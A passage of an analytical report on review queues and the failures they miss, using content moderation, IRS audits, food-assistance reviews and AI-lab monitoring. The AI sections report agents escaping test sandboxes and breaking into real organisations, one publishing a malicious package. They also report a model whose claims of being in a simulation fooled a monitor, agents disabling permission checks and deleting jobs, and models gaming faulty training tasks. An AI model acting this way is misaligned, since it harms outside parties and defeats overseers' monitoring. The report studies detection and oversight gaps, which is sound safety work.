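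Platforms can also miss severe posts in English. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the UK riots of summer 2024, and criticised Meta's ability to recognise incitement in images. Meta didn't designate the UK a high-risk location until 6 August, after all three posts had appeared. Meta raised its thresholds months later, so the higher thresholds can't have caused these misses.

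### When users report what detectors miss

User reports are valuable because they don't depend on a detector's score. A person may recognise a local slur, or know that an apparently friendly message comes from a stalker. Similarly, users at the Illinois supercomputing centre discovered two of the four attacks that the network monitor missed.

But reports did little to replace the automatic removals that Meta gave up. By Ynetnews's figures, automatic removals fell by 17.8 million in six months, while reports rose by half a million, about 3% of that drop. A report also comes only after someone has seen the post, and members of a group that shares hateful material may not want to report it. For some kinds of bullying, Meta acts only if the target reports it, but a target who hasn't seen the post or is afraid to respond won't do so. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to improve how it enforces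 these rules.

Reviewers can wrongly reject a valid user report. In their *Letter to Meta* (2025), US senators Luján, Rosen and Heinrich wrote that their staff had found many blatantly antisemitic posts that users had reported. Meta had reviewed each post twice and decided both times that it didn't break the rules. Because the staff picked them, the examples don't show how often reviewers make this mistake, but they do show that a second review can repeat it.

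Reports don't always reach a person either. Meta says it uses its technology to decide whether to act on reported posts that the technology can analyse. It has also begun using language models to take posts out of review queues when it is highly confident that they break no rule. This saves reviewers' time, and most of the posts taken out are probably harmless. But if a model is confidently wrong about a reported threat, it can remove the threat from the queue before a reviewer reads it.

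## What do random audits reveal about audits chosen by risk score?

Tax authorities choose most audits by risk, much as Meta chooses which posts to review, but they also audit some people at random. Comparing the two kinds of audit shows what a risk score misses. The best-studied case is the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which audited about 0.5% of personal tax returns in 2014.

### How the IRS chooses returns

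The IRS keeps most of its audit selection methods secret so that taxpayers can't get around them. It has disclosed more about how it checks claims for refundable tax credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The largest is the Earned Income Tax Credit, for working people on low and middle incomes. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes the process.

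Software first checks returns against a set of rules, such as whether government records contradict a claim about a child. A model then scores the returns that break a rule. Until the IRS replaced it in 2024, this model had 44 rules, each with its own confidence value, for predicting that an audit would change the return. The software ranked the returns by score, and the IRS audited from the top down until it had filled its planned workload.

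This was confidence-first triage. The score was flawed because a return could break every rule that another broke, plus others, and still score lower. That can happen if the score works like an average. A return that breaks one rule with a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9, and breaking a second rule with a confidence of 0.5 would lower its score to 0.7.

The random audits come from the IRS's National Research Program, which uses a stratified random sample. It sorts taxpayers into groups and draws at random within each group, taking a larger share of some groups, such as top earners. Analysts then weight the results, so if the programme audits one person in 1,000 in a group, each audit counts as 1,000 people. Examiners check nearly every line of the return, which makes these audits expensive. They made up about 2% of audited returns for 2014 (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring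 and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*).

The random audits show that the IRS was not concentrating its audits on the people who underpaid most. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* that people with higher incomes were more likely to underreport their tax, and that the top tenth of earners underreported the largest amounts. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than anyone except people with incomes near $1 million.

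### Ranking by probability or by amount

Black and colleagues ran the closest real test so far of ranking failures by probability against ranking them by size. They trained some models to predict the chance that a taxpayer had underreported by more than $200, and others to predict the amount underreported. Each model picked the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, about 1.1 million a year, which matched the IRS's average audit rate. The researchers tested the models on returns that the IRS had already audited at random, so they knew what each audit would find.

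| Ranking | Tax found per year | Audits that found nothing | Cost of the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability, simple model similar to the IRS's | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| By probability, more flexible model | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| By amount, more flexible model | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| By amount, with perfect knowledge | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

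Ranking by amount found more than three times as much tax as ranking by probability with the same type of model, even though far more of its audits found nothing. The IRS judges its credit audits mainly by the no-change rate, the share that find nothing. The model that found the least tax has the best no-change rate of the three real models.

The flexible probability model was better than the simple one at finding people who had underreported, but found only half as much money. It chose people with low-to-middle and middle incomes, whose errors were easy to predict, and nobody from the top fifth. Almost none of its choices were among the 1.1 million people who had underreported most, while the model that ranked by amount found 23% of them.

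Audit costs complicate this result, because an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million instead of fixing the number of audits, ranking by amount found only $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for ranking by probability. They then divided each prediction by the cost of the audit, as the expected-harm rule described earlier does with reading time. With the same budget, they found $21.1 billion using amounts and $19.0 billion using probabilities. Accounting for cost made much more difference than switching from probability to amount.

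Those two totals are probably too high. The researchers took the costs from ordinary audits, many of which consist of a brief exchange of letters, but they took the tax found from the thorough random audits. A letter asking for proof that a child lives with the taxpayer won't uncover everything that a line-by-line examination would.

Dividing by cost also sent nearly all the audits to people with low incomes. But in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the IRS's internal accounts and records of individual audits and found that an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brought in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half.

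### Which dollars count?

A team that ranks by amount still has to decide what to measure. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS's choice of what to measure largely explains why it audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They combined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits with nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and neighbourhood. They checked the estimates against voter records from North Carolina, where most voters state their race. They then used the probabilities to estimate the difference in audit rates in two ways, one that tends to understate it and one that tends to overstate it. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people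 who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, and it remained when the researchers compared claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

The IRS's software doesn't use race, but its main programme for auditing people who claim the earned income tax credit looks for overclaimed credits, while the biggest underpayments are usually of another kind. Some business owners hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit. The tax they avoid on that income can exceed the credit they wrongly receive, which was capped at $6,143 in 2014. These business owners are disproportionately not Black, while errors in claiming children, which lead to large credit overclaims, are more common among Black claimants.

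Elzayn and colleagues compared a model trained to predict overclaimed credits with one trained to predict all underpaid tax. Each model predicted dollar amounts and selected 1.45% of claimants for audit, the IRS's actual rate.

| | Ranked by overclaimed credits | Ranked by all underpaid tax |
|---|---|---|
| Selected returns with any underpaid tax | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| Average underpaid tax | $5,952 | $10,164 |
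| Selected returns with hidden business income | 31.4% | 83.9% |
| Audit rate for Black claimants | 2.84% | 0.45% |
| Audit rate for other claimants | 1.09% | 1.71% |

The rates in the first column are close to the IRS's actual rates of 3.00% and 1.04%. Both rankings found underpaid tax about 90% of the time, so a manager who looked only at that rate would not notice that one ranking found 70% more money. Similarly, Anthropic's filters missed the deleted computing jobs because they targeted a different type of serious failure.

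Ranking by all underpaid tax reversed the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues also tried ranking by the probability of an error instead of its size. This shifted audits towards Black claimants when the target was all underpaid tax, but away from them when the target was overclaimed credits. The choice between probability and amount therefore doesn't explain the gap in the IRS's audits.

Changing the target would also be expensive. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and the share of audits that go to claimants with such income would rise from 3% to 93%. The extra tax would far exceed the extra cost, but without a larger budget the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants.

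### When silence counts as an error

If someone doesn't answer an audit letter about a tax credit, the IRS usually withholds the money and records the audit as a "change", as though it had found an error. From 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of the audits chosen by its credit software ended because the taxpayer didn't respond. Some of these people were probably entitled to the money, since people with low incomes move more often and may have trouble understanding the letter or finding the documents it asks for.

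Counting unanswered audits as errors can make the wrong people look like good targets. Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, everyone replies and 80 of the returns are wrong. In the second, 50 people reply, 35 of them with wrong returns, and the other 50 never answer. The official no-change rate is 20% for the first group and 15% for the second, so the second looks like the better target. But among people who replied, examiners found no errors in 20% of the first group's returns and 30% of the second's.

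The IRS uses past audit results to plan future audits, and GAO warned that this could lead it to choose people who are unlikely to reply over people who are likely to owe money. GAO did not measure whether this had happened, and IRS officials said earlier research did not suggest that many of the people who failed to reply were eligible for the credit. In a pilot, the IRS's new scoring model had a lower no-change rate (the share of audits that end without a change to the tax return). But a high share of the audits it selected ended with no reply or an inadequate one, so some of the apparent improvement may not be real. The IRS agreed to calculate the rate with and without these audits.

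A social-media company would make the same mistake if it treated every removal that nobody appealed as correct.

### Learning only from cases someone chose

The IRS learns whether a return was wrong only if someone audits it, so even accurate audit records are incomplete. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. A model trained on past audits has few examples of the kinds of return that examiners rarely chose, so it may give those returns low scores and lead examiners to keep ignoring them. Black and colleagues and Elzayn and colleagues avoided this by training their models on random audits.

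An invented example shows how the problem can grow. A tax authority does 100 audits a year. Errors occur in 10% of credit claims and 20% of business returns, but the authority doesn't know this. It starts with more recorded errors for credit claims because it used to examine more of them. Each year it gives 80 audits to whichever kind has more recorded errors and 20 to the other.

| | Recorded errors in credit claims | Recorded errors in business returns |
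|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 |
| After 1 year | 38 | 24 |
| After 5 years | 70 | 40 |
| After 10 years | 110 | 60 |

Credit claims look worse every year, although business returns are twice as likely to be wrong. If the authority swapped the shares of audits it gives to each, it would find 18 errors a year instead of 12.

Ensign and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved mathematically why a similar loop occurs when software decides where to send police. Officers record crimes in the places they patrol, and the software uses those records to send them back, whatever the true crime rate. Reports from the public weaken the loop but can't entirely remove it. The researchers also showed that changing the software's input data can prevent the loop and let the software learn the true crime rates.

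In the tax example, the authority could divide the new errors by the number of audits for each kind of return, which would give the correct rates of 10% and 20%. This would fail if the authority stopped auditing business returns. It would also fail if the authority audited only the most suspicious returns of each kind, because the rates would then describe only those returns. Auditing a few returns of each kind at random solves both problems. A later section describes ways to mix random and targeted audits.

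AI developers can create the same loop if they retrain a monitor only on the transcripts that reviewers have read. If the monitor gives a new kind of failure a low score, nobody reads the examples that could be used to correct the monitor.

### What a random audit can't see

A random sample gives every return a known chance of being examined, but the examiner still has to recognise the problem. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) analysed 105,167 random audits for 2006 to 2013 and found that they often missed unreported income among the very rich. Examiners found that people across most of the population had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income, compared with only 0.6% for the top 0.01%.

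The IRS's ordinary audits suggest that the top 0.01% left much more tax unpaid than the random audits implied. The ordinary audits covered about 17% of this group each year and found unpaid tax worth at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed. The random audits, which are supposed to represent everyone in the group, implied less than 0.05%. Because the group is so small, chance could explain part of this difference. But if the ordinary audits caught only half of the group's evasion, the random audits should have implied twice as much unpaid tax as the ordinary ones found, and their results were precise enough to rule out a figure that high.

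Much of the missing money was in foreign accounts. After 2008 the US government put pressure on foreign banks and let people avoid prosecution by coming forward. Of those who came forward, 98 had already been through a random audit that checked whether they had declared their foreign accounts, and the examiners had flagged fewer than five of them. This comparison misses some of the examiners' successes, because people they had already caught had less reason to come forward later. But the full set of random audits also showed very little offshore evasion. In the top 0.01%, nearly 7% of people appeared on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits suggested.

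Private businesses were the other large gap. Their profits often count as the owner's personal income, but an examiner checking the owner usually didn't check the firm's own accounts. When the IRS audited a small random sample of one type of firm, S corporations, it found that they had left out about 20% of their net income. Random selection could therefore find this evasion when examiners checked the firms' accounts. Guyton and colleagues stress that they are criticizing how the IRS carried out the audits at the time. Banks began reporting foreign accounts in 2014.

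Adding estimates of the evasion that examiners missed increases total unreported income by only 11% to 29%, but it raises the top 1% of earners' share of that income from 11% in the random audits to between 20% and 44%. That last range is wide because the researchers had to make assumptions about how much examiners missed.

Random audits can miss fortunes hidden offshore, which also affects the tests that treat their results as the truth. A model trained on those results may learn to give low scores to returns that hide money this way. Black and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters less for the comparison of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, because few of them are rich.

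### Combining risk scores with AI flags

US states have a similar problem with food assistance. Under a 2025 law, states whose overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of benefits will have to cover part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. Many states use risk scores to decide which cases to check before paying. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) simulated what would happen if an AI model also read the files and flagged possible mistakes. The simulation used real errors that states had found by thoroughly reviewing random samples of cases.

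Reviewers can use a risk score to choose which case to open, but not where to look within it, so they have to search whole categories, such as earned income. An AI flag identifies a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the combined method, reviewers check the flagged cases first and then search the unflagged ones, taking each group in order of risk score.

| Method | States brought below 6%, out of 27 |
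|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Risk scores only | 25 |
| Both | 26 |

The 27 places include the District of Columbia. In the 25 where both methods reached the target, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method. AI flags were enough in California but not in Massachusetts. Like the examiners who missed foreign accounts, the simulated AI can't find what isn't in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned.

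These results are less certain than those from the tax audits, because Chohlas-Wood simulated an AI system instead of running one. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags are correct. It also assumes that a reviewer checks a flag in five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, but takes ten minutes to search a category and succeeds only half the time. Under these assumptions, a reviewer checking flags corrects 7.7 errors an hour, while a reviewer searching categories corrects only three, even if every category contains an error. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the assumptions about reviewers. Even when the simulated risk score perfectly identified the cases with errors, using it alone cost three times as much as the combined method.

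Chohlas-Wood varied most of these assumptions, and the combined method remained cheaper in most places. But 80% of flags were correct in every version of the simulation, which is far more than a detector can usually achieve when failures are rare. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, fewer than one flag in 100 was correct. At that rate, a reviewer would spend more than ten hours checking flags for each error corrected.

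In five states, the combined method cost more than using only the AI flags and starting with the kinds of error that had cost the most in the past. The risk score predicts only whether a payment is wrong by more than $56, so it doesn't distinguish a $60 error from a $600 one.

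## Which serious AI failures did monitoring miss or score low?

In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Anthropic learned of the break-ins only by searching old transcripts, in one case about seven months later.

A serious failure can go unaddressed for four reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. There may be no monitor on that traffic, or the monitor may read only a small sample of it. A monitor may read the failure but give it a low score. Or a monitor or staff member may notice the failure, but nobody follows up.

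### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of the four incidents. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The same outside company built every exercise, and each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

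| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realised that its target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account |
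| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's personal information |

Anthropic is most worried about the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged this in its reasoning in only three places, about 1% of its actions. The damage was limited, partly by luck. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them, and the public library that hosted the package removed it within an hour.

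The failure in the Opus 4.6 run gave signals that a monitor for harmful behaviour might not check for. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it tried to end the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. A simple rule that alerted staff when a model repeatedly tried to quit might have stopped this run without any assessment of whether anything in it was harmful.

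### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic began looking for such incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. It had used an AI agent to speed up the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent investigation. The set contained the fourth incident, from January.

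Anthropic then ran the scan of 481 million transcripts, which included training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs of agents that other agents had started. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

This is good evidence that break-ins of this kind were rare, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of the scan. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. The known cases may also have been easier to find, because most had already turned up in a similar search. Since Claude reviewed only transcripts with signs of internet access, the scan could also miss an agent that did serious damage without going online.

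Reading transcripts at random would have been too slow to find these incidents. The first three involved six runs among 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. Reviewers reading 50 of those transcripts a week would have found one such run about every nine years. Across all 481 million transcripts, with seven runs to find, they would have found one about every 26,000 years. Anthropic needed a targeted search, but it started one only after learning from another company's announcement what to look for.

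In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued, based partly on its monitoring, that its models were unlikely to be misbehaving on a large scale. thezvi objects that Anthropic hadn't noticed the open internet connection until the news from OpenAI. That is a fair criticism of the monitoring's coverage, but misbehaviour across much of a model's work would be far easier to notice than seven runs.

### Agents and contractors without a monitor

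No monitor recorded another incident at Anthropic, so nobody could reconstruct what had happened. According to the security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many computing jobs. Neither the company's logs nor its offline monitoring covered this employee's use of AI.

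Staff discovered that the agent had deleted jobs when they noticed the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against. If the agent had copied files instead, there might have been nothing to notice. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all AI use on its most sensitive computers.

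A much larger gap involved the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access, and that outside suppliers, some with weak screening, had vetted them. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged, so no flags reached a reviewer.

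An empty queue looks the same whether nothing is wrong or the detector's output isn't reaching it. Anyone who had counted flags by platform would have found it odd that 133 million exchanges had produced none. A seeded test, in which staff place a known failure in the stream, would have exposed the problem in minutes. A tester could have sent a forbidden question from a contractor's account and seen that Claude answered it and that no flag appeared. But someone would have had to think of testing the contractor platforms, and Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, in February 2026.

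Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms during those eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Contractors hired to test the safeguards with harmful requests | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractors | 62 | All |

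Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 conversations they read, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The review is weakest for testers whose job included making harmful requests. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have been hired as one of them, and the attacker's requests would have looked like the other testers'. Even with no misuse found in 30 of the 378 transcripts, the rest could still include about 30 that show misuse, at the 95% confidence level. It also isn't clear that anyone read a sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had passed as safe.

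### When the monitor reads one step in 500

The four break-ins happened in traffic that was nominally monitored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places the cybersecurity incidents it discusses in traffic where Anthropic's monitor reads only 0.2% of steps. The January incident may not have been monitored at all, since the monitoring system still excluded most evaluations in April.

A monitor that reads one step in 500 is still likely to read part of a long run. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. If Anthropic picked steps independently, the monitor had a 98% chance of reading at least one of them, along with the record of what came before. The chance of reading a relevant step was lower for Opus 4.7. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target and only about 260 on the real company. On the same assumption, the monitor had a 40% chance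 of reading any of those 260.

The monitor also has to flag what it reads. In a later test, Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. If the flags were spread evenly over the actions, sampling 0.2% of steps would give a 23% chance of at least one flag for Opus 4.7 and a 4% chance for Mythos 5. Reading a quarter of all steps, as Anthropic does for actions on its most common agent software, would have made a flag on Opus 4.7 almost certain. It would also have produced a few flags on Mythos 5, but probably no more than on a harmless run of the same length, because Anthropic's monitors were flagging 1% or slightly more of ordinary internal traffic in April. Distinguishing Mythos 5's attack from ordinary traffic would have taken a better monitor.

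When failures are common, even a small random sample will probably include one. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times and deliberately gave the AI agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real targets. Of the 19 such actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A reviewer who read 30 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those ten runs.

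However, reading the transcripts afterwards would have been too late to protect the targets. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI now monitors these tests as they run and controls internet access more tightly. Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had settled on its plan by action 69 but didn't publish the malicious package until about action 1,400.

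### When a model's reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its cyber classifiers normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking. "Auto mode" checks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and blocks dangerous ones before they run.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
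| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% during the attack | Flagged |
| Offline monitor, without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Not flagged |

The cyber classifiers would have ended all three runs before the models reached the internet. But the instructions alone were enough to trigger them, so they would have ended almost any exercise of this kind, which is why Anthropic leaves them off in cybersecurity tests. When nearly every run is flagged, the flag doesn't help a reviewer choose which one to read.

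Auto mode has the opposite problem with the internal research model. Auto mode's instructions allow legitimate hacking exercises, and Anthropic thinks this attack looked too much like one.

The offline monitor failed on the incident Anthropic considers most serious. It read Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated and treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

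Removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a poor remedy, though, because it would have hidden the internal research model's attack. The monitor flagged that attack only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it in its reasoning. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and use the more alarming result. This would catch both incidents, but it would double the cost of monitoring and add false alarms. Anthropic says it is working on making the monitor harder to mislead, but has not said whether it will run the monitor both ways. In the meantime, it runs an extra classifier on its internal traffic to look for similar incidents.

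Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. In its September assessment, the company withdrew that description and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed.

The most useful monitors for catching the incidents were the new real-time detectors for escapes and unexpected internet access, which Anthropic found catch this behaviour reliably. Checking whether a supposedly sealed test has reached the internet is much easier than judging whether an agent is acting recklessly, and the result doesn't depend on what the model believes. But Anthropic built these monitors after learning of the first incidents, so their success on those incidents is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of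 failure.

Three incidents are too few to tell whether worse failures generally get lower scores. The offline monitor flagged Mythos 5 far less often than Opus 4.7, while auto mode blocked Mythos 5 the most.

Future models may be harder to monitor. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models and reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

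Training is one possible cause. If the process that rewards a model has access to its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns rewards, which makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Anthropic tries to prevent this access but has repeatedly found that it happened by accident. In the August Risk Report, quoted by thezvi, the company estimates that it affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Mythos 5 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes that this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to monitors, although the company saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

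### Warnings that nobody followed up

Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted computing jobs in the two incidents described earlier. The monitor flagged both incidents, but later filters discarded them. The unmonitored agent caused similar damage. Anthropic has to extend its monitoring to catch that agent, but this would not help with Mythos Preview's deletions unless Anthropic also changed its filters.

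Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic's automated checks look for faulty training tasks, such as ones a model can complete only by cheating, and a person decides what to do about each flag. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating tasks faster than it could check them. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the pause, it flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use and brought them back only after fixing them.

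A reviewer with a long queue could easily dismiss a flag on one faulty training task because the problem seems minor. To see what many such tasks could do together, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. It then tested a model trained to cheat in this way on a simplified simulation of a real attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Anthropic suspects that faulty tasks contributed to the break-ins, though it has not found a single root cause. If it is right, the severity of each flag on its own was a poor guide to the harm that ignoring it would do.

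Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. This should help if reviewers were careless or the rules were vague. If instead reviewers had too many flags to judge, stricter rules will slow them down further unless Anthropic also adds staff or makes the automated checks more precise.

OpenAI also had an early warning. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar cites a report in which OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team saw models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it as significant. A more sensitive monitor would have added little, because people had already seen the behaviour. The team needed a clear rule about what to report and someone with the authority to act on those reports.

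Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. He says Anthropic's earlier reply did not answer this. If someone did see it, the break-ins were partly a failure to escalate, and more monitoring would fix only part of the problem.

### Failures that left no trace

People found all of these cases through something other than the usual review queue. OpenAI's announcement prompted the first search, people discovered the January incident while preparing for an outside investigation, and they noticed the unmonitored agent because jobs were missing. An agent that plants a subtle error in research may leave no such clue. The known cases therefore can't show how many serious failures monitoring misses, or which of the four causes is the most common. Dismissed flags are probably overrepresented, because they leave a record that someone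 can check later, while a failure with a low score leaves only a number similar to millions of others.

For this reason, AISI treats its counts of how often models cheat in its tests as lower bounds, even though it checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. That set off an ordinary security alert, which didn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript.

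Companies also disclose only some of the failures they find. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic asked Claude to review a draft of the August Risk Report, Claude criticised the company for redacting an entire incident that Claude judged among the most informative about alignment. Most of the cases described here come from Anthropic because it publishes unusually detailed accounts of its own mistakes, so they aren't evidence that it misses more failures than its competitors.

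Mandatory reporting would fill only part of this gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that such duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that never searches its old transcripts may have nothing to report.

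## How can a team estimate what its queue never showed it?

To estimate how many failures never reached its queue, a team has to read a random sample of the items its software discarded. Lawyers do this routinely in large lawsuits, where each side must hand over the relevant documents from among millions of emails and files. They use software to find these documents and leave the rest unread. They call the unread documents the "null set" and the share of them that is relevant "elusion". An elusion test estimates this share from a random sample of the null set.

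In a case about the price of a drug for infants with seizures, the drug company argued that an elusion test would cost too much. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) rejected this argument because the company had given no evidence of the cost.

### Four failures in 600 discarded records

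*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) used an elusion test in a study of "binding failures", bugs in which the software that runs AI models loses track of which data belongs to which operation. AI models screened 7,509 public bug and security records, kept 780 and discarded 6,729. After several rounds of review, people confirmed 264 of the 780 as binding failures.

The researchers then drew 600 of the discarded records at random. Two people judged each one independently, without seeing the models' decisions, and settled their disagreements afterwards. They found four binding failures. If the sample is typical of the discarded records,

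missed failures ≈ 6,729 × 4/600 ≈ 45

recall ≈ 264 / (264 + 45) ≈ 85%.

The sample contained only four failures, so chance has a large effect on the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for missed failures runs from 14 to 111, which puts recall between about 70% and 95%. The sample consisted of three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one failures. An estimate from the first batch alone would have been that the models missed no failures, while an estimate from the second alone would have been that they missed about 100.

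Li and colleagues tested whether at least 95% of the discarded records were correctly discarded. The models passed easily, with 99.3%. But they would also have passed if the sample had contained 21 failures, which would imply about 236 missed failures and a recall of only 53%. When failures are rare, a team should convert elusion into recall before deciding whether a filter is good enough.

The estimate also depends on a few hard judgements. The two reviewers initially disagreed about eight records, twice the number they finally counted as failures. Each failure in the sample represents about 11 discarded records, so counting two more or two fewer would have moved the estimate by about 22.

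An elusion test leaves out failures that reached a reviewer who wrongly dismissed them, as happened with some of Anthropic's faulty training tasks. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post from ACEDS, an association for e-discovery specialists, warns that reading only the null set can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. The number of failures found then becomes an estimate too, which adds uncertainty. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares ways to calculate a confidence interval for recall when the numbers found and missed are both estimated from samples.

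Lawyers often sample about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, which gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is far too wide for rare failures. In a dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius, reported by FindLaw, a sample of 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 contained two that were relevant. This implies about 490 missed documents, with an interval of roughly 60 to 1,800, whereas two percentage points of the null set would be almost 12,000. Neither side raised the test again until three weeks after their deadline for discussing better search terms. A team should decide before the test what result would make it change the filter.

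### What an empty sample proves

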